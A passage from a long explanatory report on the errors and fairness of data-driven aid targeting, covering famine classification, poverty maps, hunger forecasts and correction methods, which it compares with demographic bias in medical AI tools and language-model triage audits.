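The definition of famine may suit some populations better than others. Epidemiologist L.H. Lumey argues in Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* that the IPC developed its death-rate thresholds for rural African settings, not for cities in middle-income countries. Lumey and two co-authors argue for new measures in *Rethinking current famine classification*, using Gaza as their main example.

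These studies compare areas and countries, so they don't show whether the IPC undercounts women, ethnic minorities or displaced people more than others within the same area. There appears to be no published audit that does.

### Political pressure, blocked access and aid cuts

Governments can influence the figures directly. Reuters' *A Fatal Delay* notes that the government of the country being assessed typically heads the IPC team. In December 2024, Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC just before a report on the spread of famine, according to Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report*. The IPC's review committee still confirmed famine in five areas, and the Global Report on Food Crises' *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025) records that the government did not endorse the analysis. Both governments and rebels have obstructed the IPC to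 avoid famine declarations, according to *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing* (Masri, Nelson and colleagues, 2024).

Fighting and checkpoints can also prevent interviews, even where nobody is trying to hide the results. Like political interference, this leaves researchers without a reliable figure to check a forecast against, though it is not a model error.

Cuts to aid budgets have made such gaps more common, adding to the loss of the household surveys described earlier. The Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, co-written by a World Food Programme director, reports that the agency conducted 800,000 interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024. Eighteen of its offices ran real-time monitoring in 2025, down from 35 in 2022. The agency also reduced sample sizes and stopped monitoring some places it considered less vulnerable,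 where a new crisis could go unnoticed.

Smaller samples make it more likely that an area's estimate will fall on the wrong side of the 20% cutoff by chance. Suppose 24% of a district's people are in crisis. A simple random sample of 400 has about a 3% chance of producing an estimate below 20%, and a sample of 200 has about a 9% chance. If analysts also lean towards lower figures when the evidence is unclear, as Michelson and colleagues found, the cuts will probably increase undercounting.

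Some countries have dropped out of the totals. The Global Report on Food Crises had 2024 data for 53 of its 65 selected countries and territories, but 2025 data for only 47. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* estimates that about 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis in 2025 lived in countries without usable data. That is 13%, although the article also gives the share as nearly one in three. A fall in the published global total can therefore reflect missing countries as well as less hunger.

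The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), an American system with a similar five-phase scale, was offline from January to June 2025 after the US government paused foreign aid. It later stopped posting data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, then announced that it would resume in September 2026, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

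### Forecasts of hunger

Forecasts could fill some of these gaps. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which districts would be in crisis three, six and nine months ahead. They used data from 80 countries on rainfall, crops, food prices, conflict, displacement and disasters, with IPC and FEWS NET phases as the ground truth. Their models beat both random guessing and a forecast of no change.

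Results look extremely uneven across countries. The models scored almost perfectly in Yemen, South Sudan, Haiti and the Central African Republic, but poorly in Burundi, Mali and Nigeria. Much of this difference comes from the metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as an agency extends its list from the most likely crises to the least likely. A perfect forecast scores 1, but random guessing scores the share of cases that are crises, so high scores are easier to reach where crises are common.

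Afghanistan's two scores illustrate the problem:

| | IPC data | FEWS NET data |
|---|---|---|
| Score from random guessing | 0.907 | 0.293 |
| Model's score | 0.963 | 0.404 |
| Improvement on guessing | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| Share of the possible improvement | 60% | 16% |

The model appears to perform far better on IPC data, but its improvement over guessing was twice as large on FEWS NET data. As a share of the possible improvement, the gain was larger on IPC data. Neither comparison establishes which population the model serves better. An agency would learn more from each country's exclusion error at the cutoff the agency uses.

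The models were unreliable for the rarest events, including emergencies (phase 4 or worse) and new crises, where early warning would be most valuable. The strongest predictors were lasting conditions, such as high food prices and a national risk index. Outbreaks of violence had little influence on the forecasts, although Machefer and colleagues estimate that they raise the probability of a crisis three months later by 2 to 5 percentage points. Such a model may therefore recognise places that are often hungry but miss a crisis in a normally stable district after an attack.

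The World Food Programme announced at the relaunch of HungerMap Live that the platform now covers more than 50 countries and forecasts food needs in 16 of the worst-affected. The Center for Global Development article reports 95% accuracy for 30-day forecasts of food consumption, without defining accuracy or breaking it down by country. The high figure may partly reflect how little diets change in a month. If 40% of families ate poorly last month and 42% do now, repeating last month's figure would be off by only about 5% of the true value. The agency's announcement doesn't give accuracy by country either, and there appears to be no public fairness audit of the forecasts.

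Finer maps are even harder to check. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026) used AI to turn hunger estimates for Nigeria's states into estimates for local government areas. The surveys behind these estimates are representative only at state level, so errors within a state are difficult to measure.

### Displaced people and refugees

Displacement changes an area's population as well as the share of people in need. In a sudden emergency in 2025, the World Food Programme (WFP) and the non-profit Flowminder used phone operators' data to find where displaced people had gone, and the WFP delivered rations to 70,000 of them. The Center for Global Development article includes no estimate of how many displaced people the data missed. This method would miss families without phones, as happened in Togo.

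In Lebanon, UN agencies have ranked Syrian refugee families for aid with a formula that predicts spending per person from registration data, such as family size, age and disability. The formula works much like a proxy means test, so it also misses a sudden loss of income.

As in Malawi, error rates are not very informative when almost everyone qualifies. If 90% of refugee families qualify and the budget covers 40% of families, a perfect formula would have an exclusion error of 56%, compared with 60% for a lottery. An auditor would need to check whether the formula ranks the families in the deepest hardship first, and whether it does so equally well for, say, families headed by women and families in remote settlements. No public audit of this kind appears to exist for Lebanon's formula. The satellite model described earlier, which researchers tested in refugee camps, can't fill this gap because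 it estimates the wealth of places rather than families.

### Damage after earthquakes, floods and war

Damage maps are made by comparing images from before and after a disaster. Radar satellites are useful because they work at night and through cloud, and a collapsed building reflects their signal differently from an intact one. The World Food Programme and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University have automated this comparison with free radar images, and aid workers received the maps soon after Myanmar's 2025 earthquake. The method costs far less than buying detailed images, according to the Center for Global Development article, which gives no error rates.

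Errors are likely to be uneven for physical reasons. The smallest detail visible in free radar images may be 20 metres across, an area of 400 square metres. A warehouse can fill that area, but a 40-square-metre house covers only a tenth of it, so the house's collapse changes the signal much less. Floodwater is easy to see in open fields but harder to detect between buildings, because walls reflect the radar signal back to the satellite. In a long war, repeated attacks and rebuilding make it difficult to choose a "before" image. It is unknown how much these problems affect poor neighbourhoods.

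Even with a perfect damage map, an agency still has to estimate how many people lived in the damaged buildings. Suppose two neighbourhoods each lose 100 buildings, which housed 5 people each in the first neighbourhood and 20 each in the second. Then 500 people lose their homes in the first and 2,000 in the second. An agency that allocated tents by the number of damaged buildings would give both neighbourhoods the same number of tents.

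No public audit appears to test whether the Myanmar maps missed more damage in some neighbourhoods or among some groups. The Bangladeshi flood study discussed earlier evened out its predictions between districts, but not its errors. A proper audit would need to inspect a random sample of buildings, including some mapped as intact, because checking only those mapped as damaged can't reveal damage the map missed.

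## Turning predictions into aid decisions, and the corrections tried

Maps, phone scores and household formulas produce estimates on a continuous scale, but most programmes turn them into yes-or-no decisions. Places on the eligible side of a cutoff get the full payment and the rest get nothing, so a small error near the cutoff can deprive a village of all its aid.

Suppose a programme pays every neighbourhood that a map scores below 20 on a 100-point asset scale. Suppose also that the map's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, which is about what an R² of 0.75 implies for African survey data. A neighbourhood with a true score of 5 then has a 6% chance of being scored too high to receive aid. The chance is 42% for a neighbourhood with a true score of 18. A neighbourhood at 22, which is hardly better off, has the same chance of receiving the full payment.

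The damage depends on how many places lie near the cutoff, which varies widely between countries. According to survey data in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, neighbourhoods have an average score of 19.7 in Malawi, with a standard deviation of 9.3, and 59.4 in Egypt, with a standard deviation of 11.8. If the scores follow bell curves, about 40% of Malawi's neighbourhoods are within 5 points of a cutoff of 20, compared with fewer than 1% of Egypt's. A map that is equally accurate in both countries would therefore cause far more mistakes in Malawi.

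### Adjusting urban and rural averages

In their ten-country study, Aiken and colleagues tried to correct the maps' tendency to make rural areas look richer and cities look poorer than they are. Using the training data, they compared average predicted and surveyed wealth separately for urban and rural places, then shifted every prediction in each group by the difference.

For example, suppose a model overestimates rural wealth by 0.10 units on average and underestimates urban wealth by 0.15. Correcting for these errors lowers a village's predicted score from −0.80 to −0.90 and raises an urban neighbourhood's from −0.85 to −0.70. The village now ranks as poorer than the neighbourhood and takes its place on the list.

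When the researchers used each place's official urban or rural status, this adjustment often brought the division of aid closer to the survey-based one. It barely changed overall accuracy, raising R² and rank correlation by at most 0.02. But it shifted aid towards rural areas in every country, including the Philippines and the United States, where the original maps already gave rural areas too much. In Mexico, where rural areas had received slightly too little, the adjustment gave them too much.

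The adjustment fails in the Philippines because it corrects only shrinkage toward the mean, but the main fault there appears to be the urban shortcut. Adding the same amount to every urban score makes poor urban neighbourhoods look even richer.

### Separate cutoffs

Aiken and colleagues also tried setting separate quotas for urban and rural places. They used the training data to work out what share of each group should receive aid, then selected those shares from separate urban and rural rankings. When they used official urban and rural labels, the resulting division of aid was statistically indistinguishable from the survey-based one in all ten countries.

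This success was almost guaranteed, as the researchers acknowledge, because the training and test places were random samples from the same survey. An agency would usually have to take its shares from an older survey. If many poor families had moved to the cities since then, the aid reserved for them would still go to the countryside.

Separate cutoffs also change only how much aid each group gets and don't improve the choice of places within each group. In the invented country of 1,000 districts, they would produce the swap described earlier, which raised urban recall but reached fewer poor districts overall.

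Adjusting the averages has the same limitation, since adding a constant to every urban score leaves the order of urban places unchanged. Many of the mistakes on the ten national lists moved aid between villages or between urban neighbourhoods, and neither correction can fix those.

Both methods also require an urban or rural label for every place, including unsurveyed ones. When the researchers predicted these labels from the satellite images, neither method improved the division of aid much. They suggest that the urban predictions were too similar to the wealth predictions to add much information. If a poor market town looks like a city, for instance, the model overestimates its wealth and labels it urban, so the adjustment raises its score further.

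Global datasets of urban and rural areas are becoming more detailed, but Aiken and colleagues left open whether they are accurate enough for reserving aid by type of place. Reserving aid this way is also simpler than setting separate cutoffs for groups of people, a practice that raises legal questions in hiring.

### Undoing shrinkage without new surveys

Another approach stretches the whole scale of predictions instead of moving groups up or down. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions* starts from the observation that predictions and true wealth have a roughly linear relationship:

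prediction = k × true wealth + m

The researchers estimate k and m from surveyed places that they kept out of training, and then reverse the formula:

corrected estimate = (prediction − m) ÷ k

In the African data, k was about 0.79. If average wealth is 32.6 points and the predictions are right on average, m is about 6.8. The model would typically predict a score of 14.7 for a village whose true score is 10, and the correction would bring it back to 10.

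The correction also magnifies random errors, because it divides them by 0.79 too. With an original R² of 0.75, the typical error for a single village would grow by about 15% and R² would fall to about 0.67. The retrained model described earlier, which also removed shrinkage, had a similar loss of accuracy.

The linear correction does not change the order of the villages either. It therefore helps an agency that counts the villages below a fixed score or divides a budget between regions, but not one that pays the 200 poorest villages.

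The paper's preferred method, based on a statistical result called Tweedie's formula, allows the correction to vary along the scale:

corrected estimate = (ŷ + σ² × d log p(ŷ)/dŷ) ÷ k

Here ŷ is the prediction, σ² is the variance of the noise, and p is the distribution of predictions. The derivative is positive where higher predictions are more common than lower ones, as they usually are among poor places. In their tests on real data, the researchers set k to 1 to isolate the effect of the added term. With that setting, the plus sign in the published formula would make poor places look even richer, so the improvement they report implies that they subtracted the term.

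A test of the method on about 69,000 survey clusters from 30 countries compared average predicted and surveyed wealth in each district. The correction raised the slope of predictions against true wealth from 0.83 to 0.90 and reduced the average error from 2.67 points to 2.39. In districts with at least 100 surveyed clusters, the slope reached 0.99. The correction therefore works best for averages over many places, but an aid decision about a single village has to rely on one score.

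A second test used aid projects funded by the World Bank and the Chinese government. For 29 combinations of funder and project type, the researchers compared wealth in districts with and without projects, three to eight years later. They calculated each difference from surveyed wealth and again from predicted wealth. The correction reduced the average gap between the two results from 0.69 points to 0.57. For World Bank communications projects, it moved the predicted difference from 1.60 to 0.84, closer to the surveyed difference of 0.50. For World Bank health projects, it made the estimate slightly worse.

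The researchers warn that the method removes only the bias caused by shrinkage. It adjusts equal predictions equally, so if a score of 25 is too high for a slum but right for a village, the method can't correct the slum's score without also changing the village's.

### Pay, withhold or survey

The corrections so far give each place a single estimate. Pettersson and colleagues instead use the uncertainty of each estimate to decide where an agency can rely on the map and where it should send interviewers.

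Their model predicts a low, a middle and a high value for each neighbourhood. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true score 90% of the time, but at first it did so only 79.5% of the time. The researchers corrected this with a method called conformal prediction. They checked the ranges against surveyed neighbourhoods that the model had not seen, and widened them all by the same amount until they contained 90% of the true scores.

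An interval of the median width, 28.7 points, centred on the average score runs from 18.1 to 46.8. Households at the low end have few durable possessions, while those at the high end have televisions and refrigerators. About 40% of all surveyed neighbourhoods fall within this range, so even with an R² of 0.75 the model often can't separate a poor neighbourhood from a fairly comfortable one.

An agency can make better use of the predictions if it only wants to know whether a neighbourhood is below 20. The table compares four ways of deciding this.

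| Method | Poor neighbourhoods wrongly cleared | Other neighbourhoods wrongly classed as poor | Neighbourhoods decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single predictions | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Unadjusted intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Standard adjusted intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Intervals adjusted for the cutoff | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

With single predictions, a fifth of poor neighbourhoods would lose their aid. The standard intervals are much safer but leave two thirds of neighbourhoods undecided. Pettersson and colleagues designed the last method, which sets the two ends of the interval separately. It uses surveyed poor neighbourhoods to adjust the lower end, so that only 5% of them have an interval entirely above the cutoff. It then uses neighbourhoods above the cutoff to adjust the upper end. An agency that considers missing a poor neighbourhood worse than paying a richer one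 can set a stricter limit for the first error.

To allocate aid, the agency then does one of three things in each neighbourhood:

- Withhold aid if the whole interval is above the cutoff.
- Pay without a visit if the whole interval is below it.
- Send interviewers if the interval includes the cutoff, and pay if they find that the neighbourhood qualifies.

The agency first decides what share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to miss. A program then tries different levels of caution for the second step, from paying every neighbourhood it has not ruled out to surveying them all. It picks the level that delivers the most money to each eligible neighbourhood.

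Pettersson and colleagues simulated this in 17 countries, using models trained only on data from other countries and treating the poorest quarter of each country's neighbourhoods as eligible. On average, the procedure delivered more money per eligible neighbourhood than paying everyone, surveying everyone or using standard intervals. This held for every share of eligible neighbourhoods the agency was willing to miss, from none to 30%.

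The size of this advantage depends heavily on the assumed budget. The researchers assumed that a survey costs $100 per neighbourhood and that the whole budget is just enough to survey every neighbourhood, which would leave nothing for aid. With a budget ten times as large, a full survey would leave $3,600 for each eligible neighbourhood, compared with $4,000 if the agency already knew which neighbourhoods were eligible, so no map could improve on the full survey by more than 11%. The procedure is most useful to agencies whose budgets are small compared with the cost of surveying every neighbourhood. It also assumes that interviewers always classify a neighbourhood correctly.

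The limit on missed neighbourhoods applies to the country as a whole, so one group can still do much worse than another. If a tenth of poor neighbourhoods are urban, a rule that wrongly denies aid to 32% of those and 2% of the rural ones misses only 5% overall. This risk is realistic because, in the researchers' maps, the procedure tended to withhold aid from dense city centres and pay poor rural areas directly. But it sent interviewers to many smaller cities and the edges of larger ones, which should help poor neighbourhoods there.

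Pettersson and colleagues suggest adjusting the intervals separately for each group, but have not tested this. To use their method with a 5% limit, the agency would need survey data from at least 20 poor urban neighbourhoods. With exactly 20, the most misleading one would determine the adjustment for all the others.

### Weighing errors by depth of poverty

The economists' objection to counting errors also applies to a limit on missed neighbourhoods. Pettersson and colleagues concede this and note that paying a neighbourhood slightly above the cutoff may do more good than spending the money on another survey.

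*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* shows how the choice of goal affects who gets money. If a government knew everyone's consumption and wanted only to reduce the number of poor people, it would pay those nearest the poverty line. It could lift ten families that are each 10 cents a day below the line out of poverty for the same money as one that is a dollar below.

A government that has to rely on observable traits avoids this problem if it aims to reduce the poverty gap, the total shortfall below the poverty line. A dollar reduces the shortfall only if the family that receives it is still poor, so the next dollar should go to the type of household most likely to be poor. If 80% of landless families and 30% of shopkeepers' families are poor, landless families receive all the money until only 30% of them remain poor. After that, both groups receive money and their poverty rates fall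 together.

The paper proves that this rule also minimises the highest poverty rate left in any type of household. This fairness guarantee is strong, but it covers only household types defined by the traits in the formula. The researchers left out ethnicity, tribe, religion and caste because they are politically sensitive, so a minority could still have a higher poverty rate than the rule's calculations show.

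In data from 34 countries, the rule reduced the number of poor people at no greater cost than a rule designed for that purpose, partly because the second rule requires statistical estimates that are harder to make. It also produced only 1% less welfare, measured by the average logarithm of consumption, than a rule that aimed for welfare directly.

Both results are for payments that vary with the estimate. If each country instead paid a single amount or nothing, reducing extreme poverty to 1% would cost 39% more.

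### Adding community knowledge

An agency can also use a map to choose villages and let the residents choose households. This suits satellite maps, which can't distinguish between neighbours, but the residents can't undo the map's mistakes. If the map makes their village look too rich to qualify, they receive no money to distribute.

IFPRI's *Who gets what?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers varied budgets and selection rules in 180 Ethiopian communities. Local leaders with more discretion reached poorer households and households affected by conflict, which fixed rules were more likely to miss.

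When the researchers cut the budget, the leaders mostly kept the same households on the list and paid each less. An audit of exclusion error would not detect the smaller payments.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* simulates another Ethiopian programme, and its results support the opposite response. When the budget was small and officials had data on only a fifth of households, larger payments to fewer people produced more welfare. However, the welfare formula counts only consumption, and a leader who lives among the families left out may have other reasons to share the money widely.

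*A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) proposes using community knowledge but holding meetings in only a small sample of communities. Residents there rank households by need, and a statistical model estimates the weights on household traits that best reproduce their rankings. Officials then use the resulting formula in the other communities. This spares most residents a meeting that takes half a day on average and can humiliate people whom their neighbours publicly rank as poor.

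The formula would also reproduce any prejudice in the rankings, for example against a minority or recent arrivals, and spread it to communities that never took part. It would lose most of the Ethiopian leaders' advantage, because it can use only traits that officials record. Local involvement also does not ensure that people accept the outcome. In their Afghan study, Aiken and colleagues cite some research in which communities preferred to choose for themselves, and other research in which they considered that method less legitimate.

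### Spending on finding the poor or on paying them

Every questionnaire, survey visit and community meeting costs money that could go to poor families. How much of the budget to spend on them depends on how much a wrong decision wastes.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that reducing extreme poverty to 1% in each of the 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year with the best available targeting rules, about four times the $52 billion it would cost if governments knew everyone's consumption. The ratio between the two costs ranges from 1.3 to 14.7 across countries and is higher where few people are poor. In some of the poorest countries, equal payments to everyone would cost little more than targeted ones, so better targeting can save little there.

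In the same paper, using only a household's region and whether it is urban or rural raises the total cost by 45%. In Togo, using only satellite data costs 18% more than using household questionnaires, but 24% less than paying everyone the same amount. The questionnaires would cost an extra $16 million and save $272 million in payments, or $17 for every dollar spent.

A smaller programme would benefit much less, because visiting every household costs the same while the savings shrink with the budget. If the savings stayed proportional to the money paid out, the questionnaires would cost more than they saved in programmes paying out less than about $90 million a year. Many real programmes are smaller, although they can limit the cost by covering only part of the country.

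The surveys used to train models are an even better investment. Cutting the training data by 10% raised the cost of the programme by about 1%. If adding 10% more data lowered the cost by about 1%, it would save around $3 billion a year worldwide, for surveys costing tens of millions. Nobody has tested that extrapolation, but the gap is so wide that the recent cuts to household surveys appear to cost any donor planning transfers on this scale more than they save.

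Other researchers argue that agencies often spend too much effort on prediction. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) found that when resources are very limited and a model has even a little predictive power, reaching more people does far more good than improving the model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) concluded from theory and a case study that better prediction is not always the most important improvement. These comparisons measure the benefits of each improvement, so an agency also has to consider the costs.

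*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* simulates aid programmes in Ethiopia using survey data on 4,694 households. A questionnaire costs $13 per household and a payment is $100, both adjusted for local prices. The typical programme in the simulation has data on 20% of households and pays 5% of them. If the goal is to reach as many poor households as possible, this programme already divides its money well between data collection and payments, and it should expand both together as its budget grows.

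The answer changes if the programme places more value on helping poorer recipients, using the same welfare formula as the Togo study. The typical programme should then pay fewer households and collect more data, and a new programme should spend much of its initial budget on questionnaires. An agency therefore has to decide how much more it values helping the very poorest before it can work out how much to spend on finding them.

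## Medical diagnosis tools: the same faults and different ones

Hospitals also use algorithms to decide who gets scarce help. Researchers can often examine these tools more closely than poverty maps, because medical records show how ill the patients turned out to be.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known case is a tool that assigns extra care rather than one that diagnoses. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one such algorithm gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme.

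At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, and did so about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because unequal access to care reduced spending on them. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their costs accurately.

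The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, using different targets.

| How the top 3% were chosen | Black share |
|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 17.7% |
| Original algorithm, after the simulated swaps | 46.5% |
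| New model trained to predict cost | 14.1% |
| New model trained to predict chronic illness | 26.7% |

The swaps relied on data about how ill patients turned out to be, which isn't available when an algorithm makes its predictions. The new models give a more realistic idea of what a better target can achieve, and the Black share still nearly doubled with them.

Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so about 4.5% of Black patients were above the cutoff, compared with 2.8% of White patients. The tool would have appeared biased against White patients under the four-fifths rule.

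In poverty mapping, the closest counterpart is a map trained on an asset index and used to find people who consume too little. Assets can fail to show that a household is short of food, much as cost failed to show how ill Black patients were. The hospital's records included both cost and illness, so Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias and retrain the model. Many household surveys record only assets, so they can't be used to measure the equivalent bias.

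The choice of target may matter even more for maps than for the hospital models. Hospital models trained on different targets made highly correlated predictions, yet the Black share of selected patients still changed a great deal. In Malawi, assets and consumption ranked households very differently, although those data do not show which groups would gain or lose aid.

Patients who rarely see a doctor lose help under the hospital tool because their low costs make them look healthy. Phone scores partly reverse this pattern, since subscribers who make few calls tend to look poor and so gain help. Phone targeting does the same harm as the hospital tool only to people with no phone records at all.

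### Missed illness on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three American collections totalling 707,626 X-rays. They measured how often the models labelled ill patients as having no disease, which is the medical equivalent of exclusion error.

In the largest collection, from Boston, the models missed illness more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They often missed it even more in people who belonged to two of these groups. For example, they missed more illness in Hispanic women than in White women. But in a collection from the National Institutes of Health, men and patients over 80 fared worst, although the test included very few people that old.

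Some of these gaps can arise even if a model reads every group's X-rays equally well. Young patients are less often ill, so an ambiguous X-ray from a young person is more likely to be harmless. A model that learns this will miss a larger share of the young people who are ill. The household formula described earlier missed more of the urban poor for the same reason.

As with aid, the choice of measure can reverse the result. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated the share of patients cleared by a model who were actually ill, and it was lower for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones.

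The diagnoses used as ground truth are uncertain too. Software had extracted them from medical reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for all groups. The reports could also contain the doctors' biases. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) raises the general problem in its title. Poverty maps have the same weakness. If doctors overlook illness in one group, or a survey misses poverty, a model can reproduce the error and still pass a test that contains it.

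A shortage of training data explains less in medicine than one might expect. Women made up 48% of the Boston images, yet the models missed more of their illnesses than men's, and the models did not consistently perform worst on the smallest overlapping groups. Missing data sometimes has a clearer effect in poverty mapping. For example, the satellite model tested in refugee camps improved after researchers retrained it on local surveys.

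Medical data also omit people who seldom see a doctor. Like Togolese villagers without phones, they are missing from both the training data and the test data, so a hospital auditing its model cannot count them among the patients the model missed.

### Reading race from an image

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models that could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally assume they cannot do themselves. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random non-member. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, where guessing would give 0.5.

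The researchers could not identify what in the X-rays let the models predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. A ninth of an X-ray usually worked almost as well as the whole image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, by contrast, found that models using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well but race less accurately. The models seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differed between the groups.

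A model that can recognise race may not use it when looking for disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using 3,456 models trained in various ways on the Boston X-rays. They measured how much information about age, race and sex each model encoded while learning to detect disease. Models that encoded more of it also had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed illness, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five examples reported. The largest gaps, between age groups, reached 30 percentage points.

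In satellite mapping, the corresponding shortcut is to recognise cities and treat them as wealthy. Aiken and colleagues found a clear link between this shortcut and the division of aid only in the United States. The X-ray evidence is stronger, partly because Yang and colleagues trained their models in many different ways, while the satellite models for each country differed only in the random split of the data.

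Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a correlation with no real clinical basis, but living in a city really is associated with wealth in many countries. Removing all signs of urbanisation from a map would therefore discard useful information. Age is similar in medicine, since many diseases become more common as people get older.

There appears to be no published test of whether satellite models can recognise a village's caste or religion the way X-ray models recognise a patient's race. The Indian audit described earlier used only night lights and coordinates.

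### Moving a fair model to another hospital

Yang and colleagues could often remove the gaps when they tested models on the collection used for training. An ordinary model's rate of missed cases of enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several training methods closed this gap with little loss of accuracy. For the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps had less evenly calibrated scores, which is the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem describes.

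The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, they tended to be less fair. In another 3, the relationship between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

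The study's 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, describes one such failure. A model trained on X-rays from Stanford missed illness about equally often in men and women there. On the Boston X-rays, the miss rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, creating a gap of about 3 points. Yang and colleagues found that models encoding less information about patients' age, race and sex were often the fairest in new hospitals. A hospital choosing a model might therefore do better to check how much of this information the model encodes than how small the gap was in the developer's own data.

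Overall accuracy can also fall. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) when researchers tested them on outside data. In most of these tests, the models still detected more than 85% of ill patients, so the main problem was more false alarms.

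Poverty maps also lose accuracy in countries left out of training, but less is known about whether a map that is fair in the training countries is also fair in new ones. Aiken and colleagues tested their urban and rural corrections on places from the same surveys they had used to calculate the corrections. The X-ray results give reason to doubt that a correction that works in Kenya would also work in Somalia. Unlike a hospital, which can check a model on its own past patients before using it, an agency working in a country without a survey has nothing to check a map against.

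### Whether newer models have narrowed the gaps

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. For X-rays, the text can come from radiologists' reports, so developers do not need to label each disease. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, CheXzero, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. CheXzero detected three conditions at least as accurately as the radiologists, but its rates of missed illness differed more between demographic groups than theirs did.

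This comparison included few patients from some groups. If the test X-rays had the same racial mix as the full collection they came from, only about 36 were of Black patients. The researchers also found large gaps in a much bigger Spanish collection, where the rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between young and old patients for 45.

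General-purpose models add another risk, because the user's prompt can change how they behave. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, gave vision-language models example cases before asking them to assess skin lesions or chest X-rays. The models learned from the examples how common the disease was in each group and applied those rates to new patients. Their performance also differed across groups even after the researchers accounted for the disease rates. A hospital could therefore introduce bias by choosing unrepresentative examples.

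*Hearsay* (2026) found that models produced diagnoses even when given no image, and that these diagnoses varied with the written description of the patient's demographic group. This resembles asking a language model to estimate a place's wealth from its name alone, except that the person using the map knows there was no image, while a doctor may assume that the model used the scan.

Researchers usually audit language models by presenting the same case several times and changing only the patient's description. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a large audit by Omar and colleagues, which ran 1,000 emergency cases through nine models with 32 variations of each. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced imaging for patients with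 high incomes. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 500 cases, found that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o in this respect and seemed worse on several measures.

Other audits are more encouraging. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026), Lee, Shang and colleagues asked seven models to rate the urgency of 190 real emergency cases, each presented with 12 combinations of race and sex. Five models' ratings showed statistically significant differences across these combinations. On a five-level scale where 1 is most urgent, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and White men 3.05. Asking models to reason step by step usually reduced the differences, and the reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant differences.

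But o3-mini was not more accurate. In a separate test on hospital records, it rated 43% of patients as less urgent than the nurses had, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. A model that underestimates every patient's urgency equally can look fair in an audit that changes only the patient's race and sex.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown differences between groups in pain treatment. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 later models and found no difference by race or sex that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Their evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for treatment. In the first part of the study, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Across models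 and settings, the share of responses that gave the same White male patients the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

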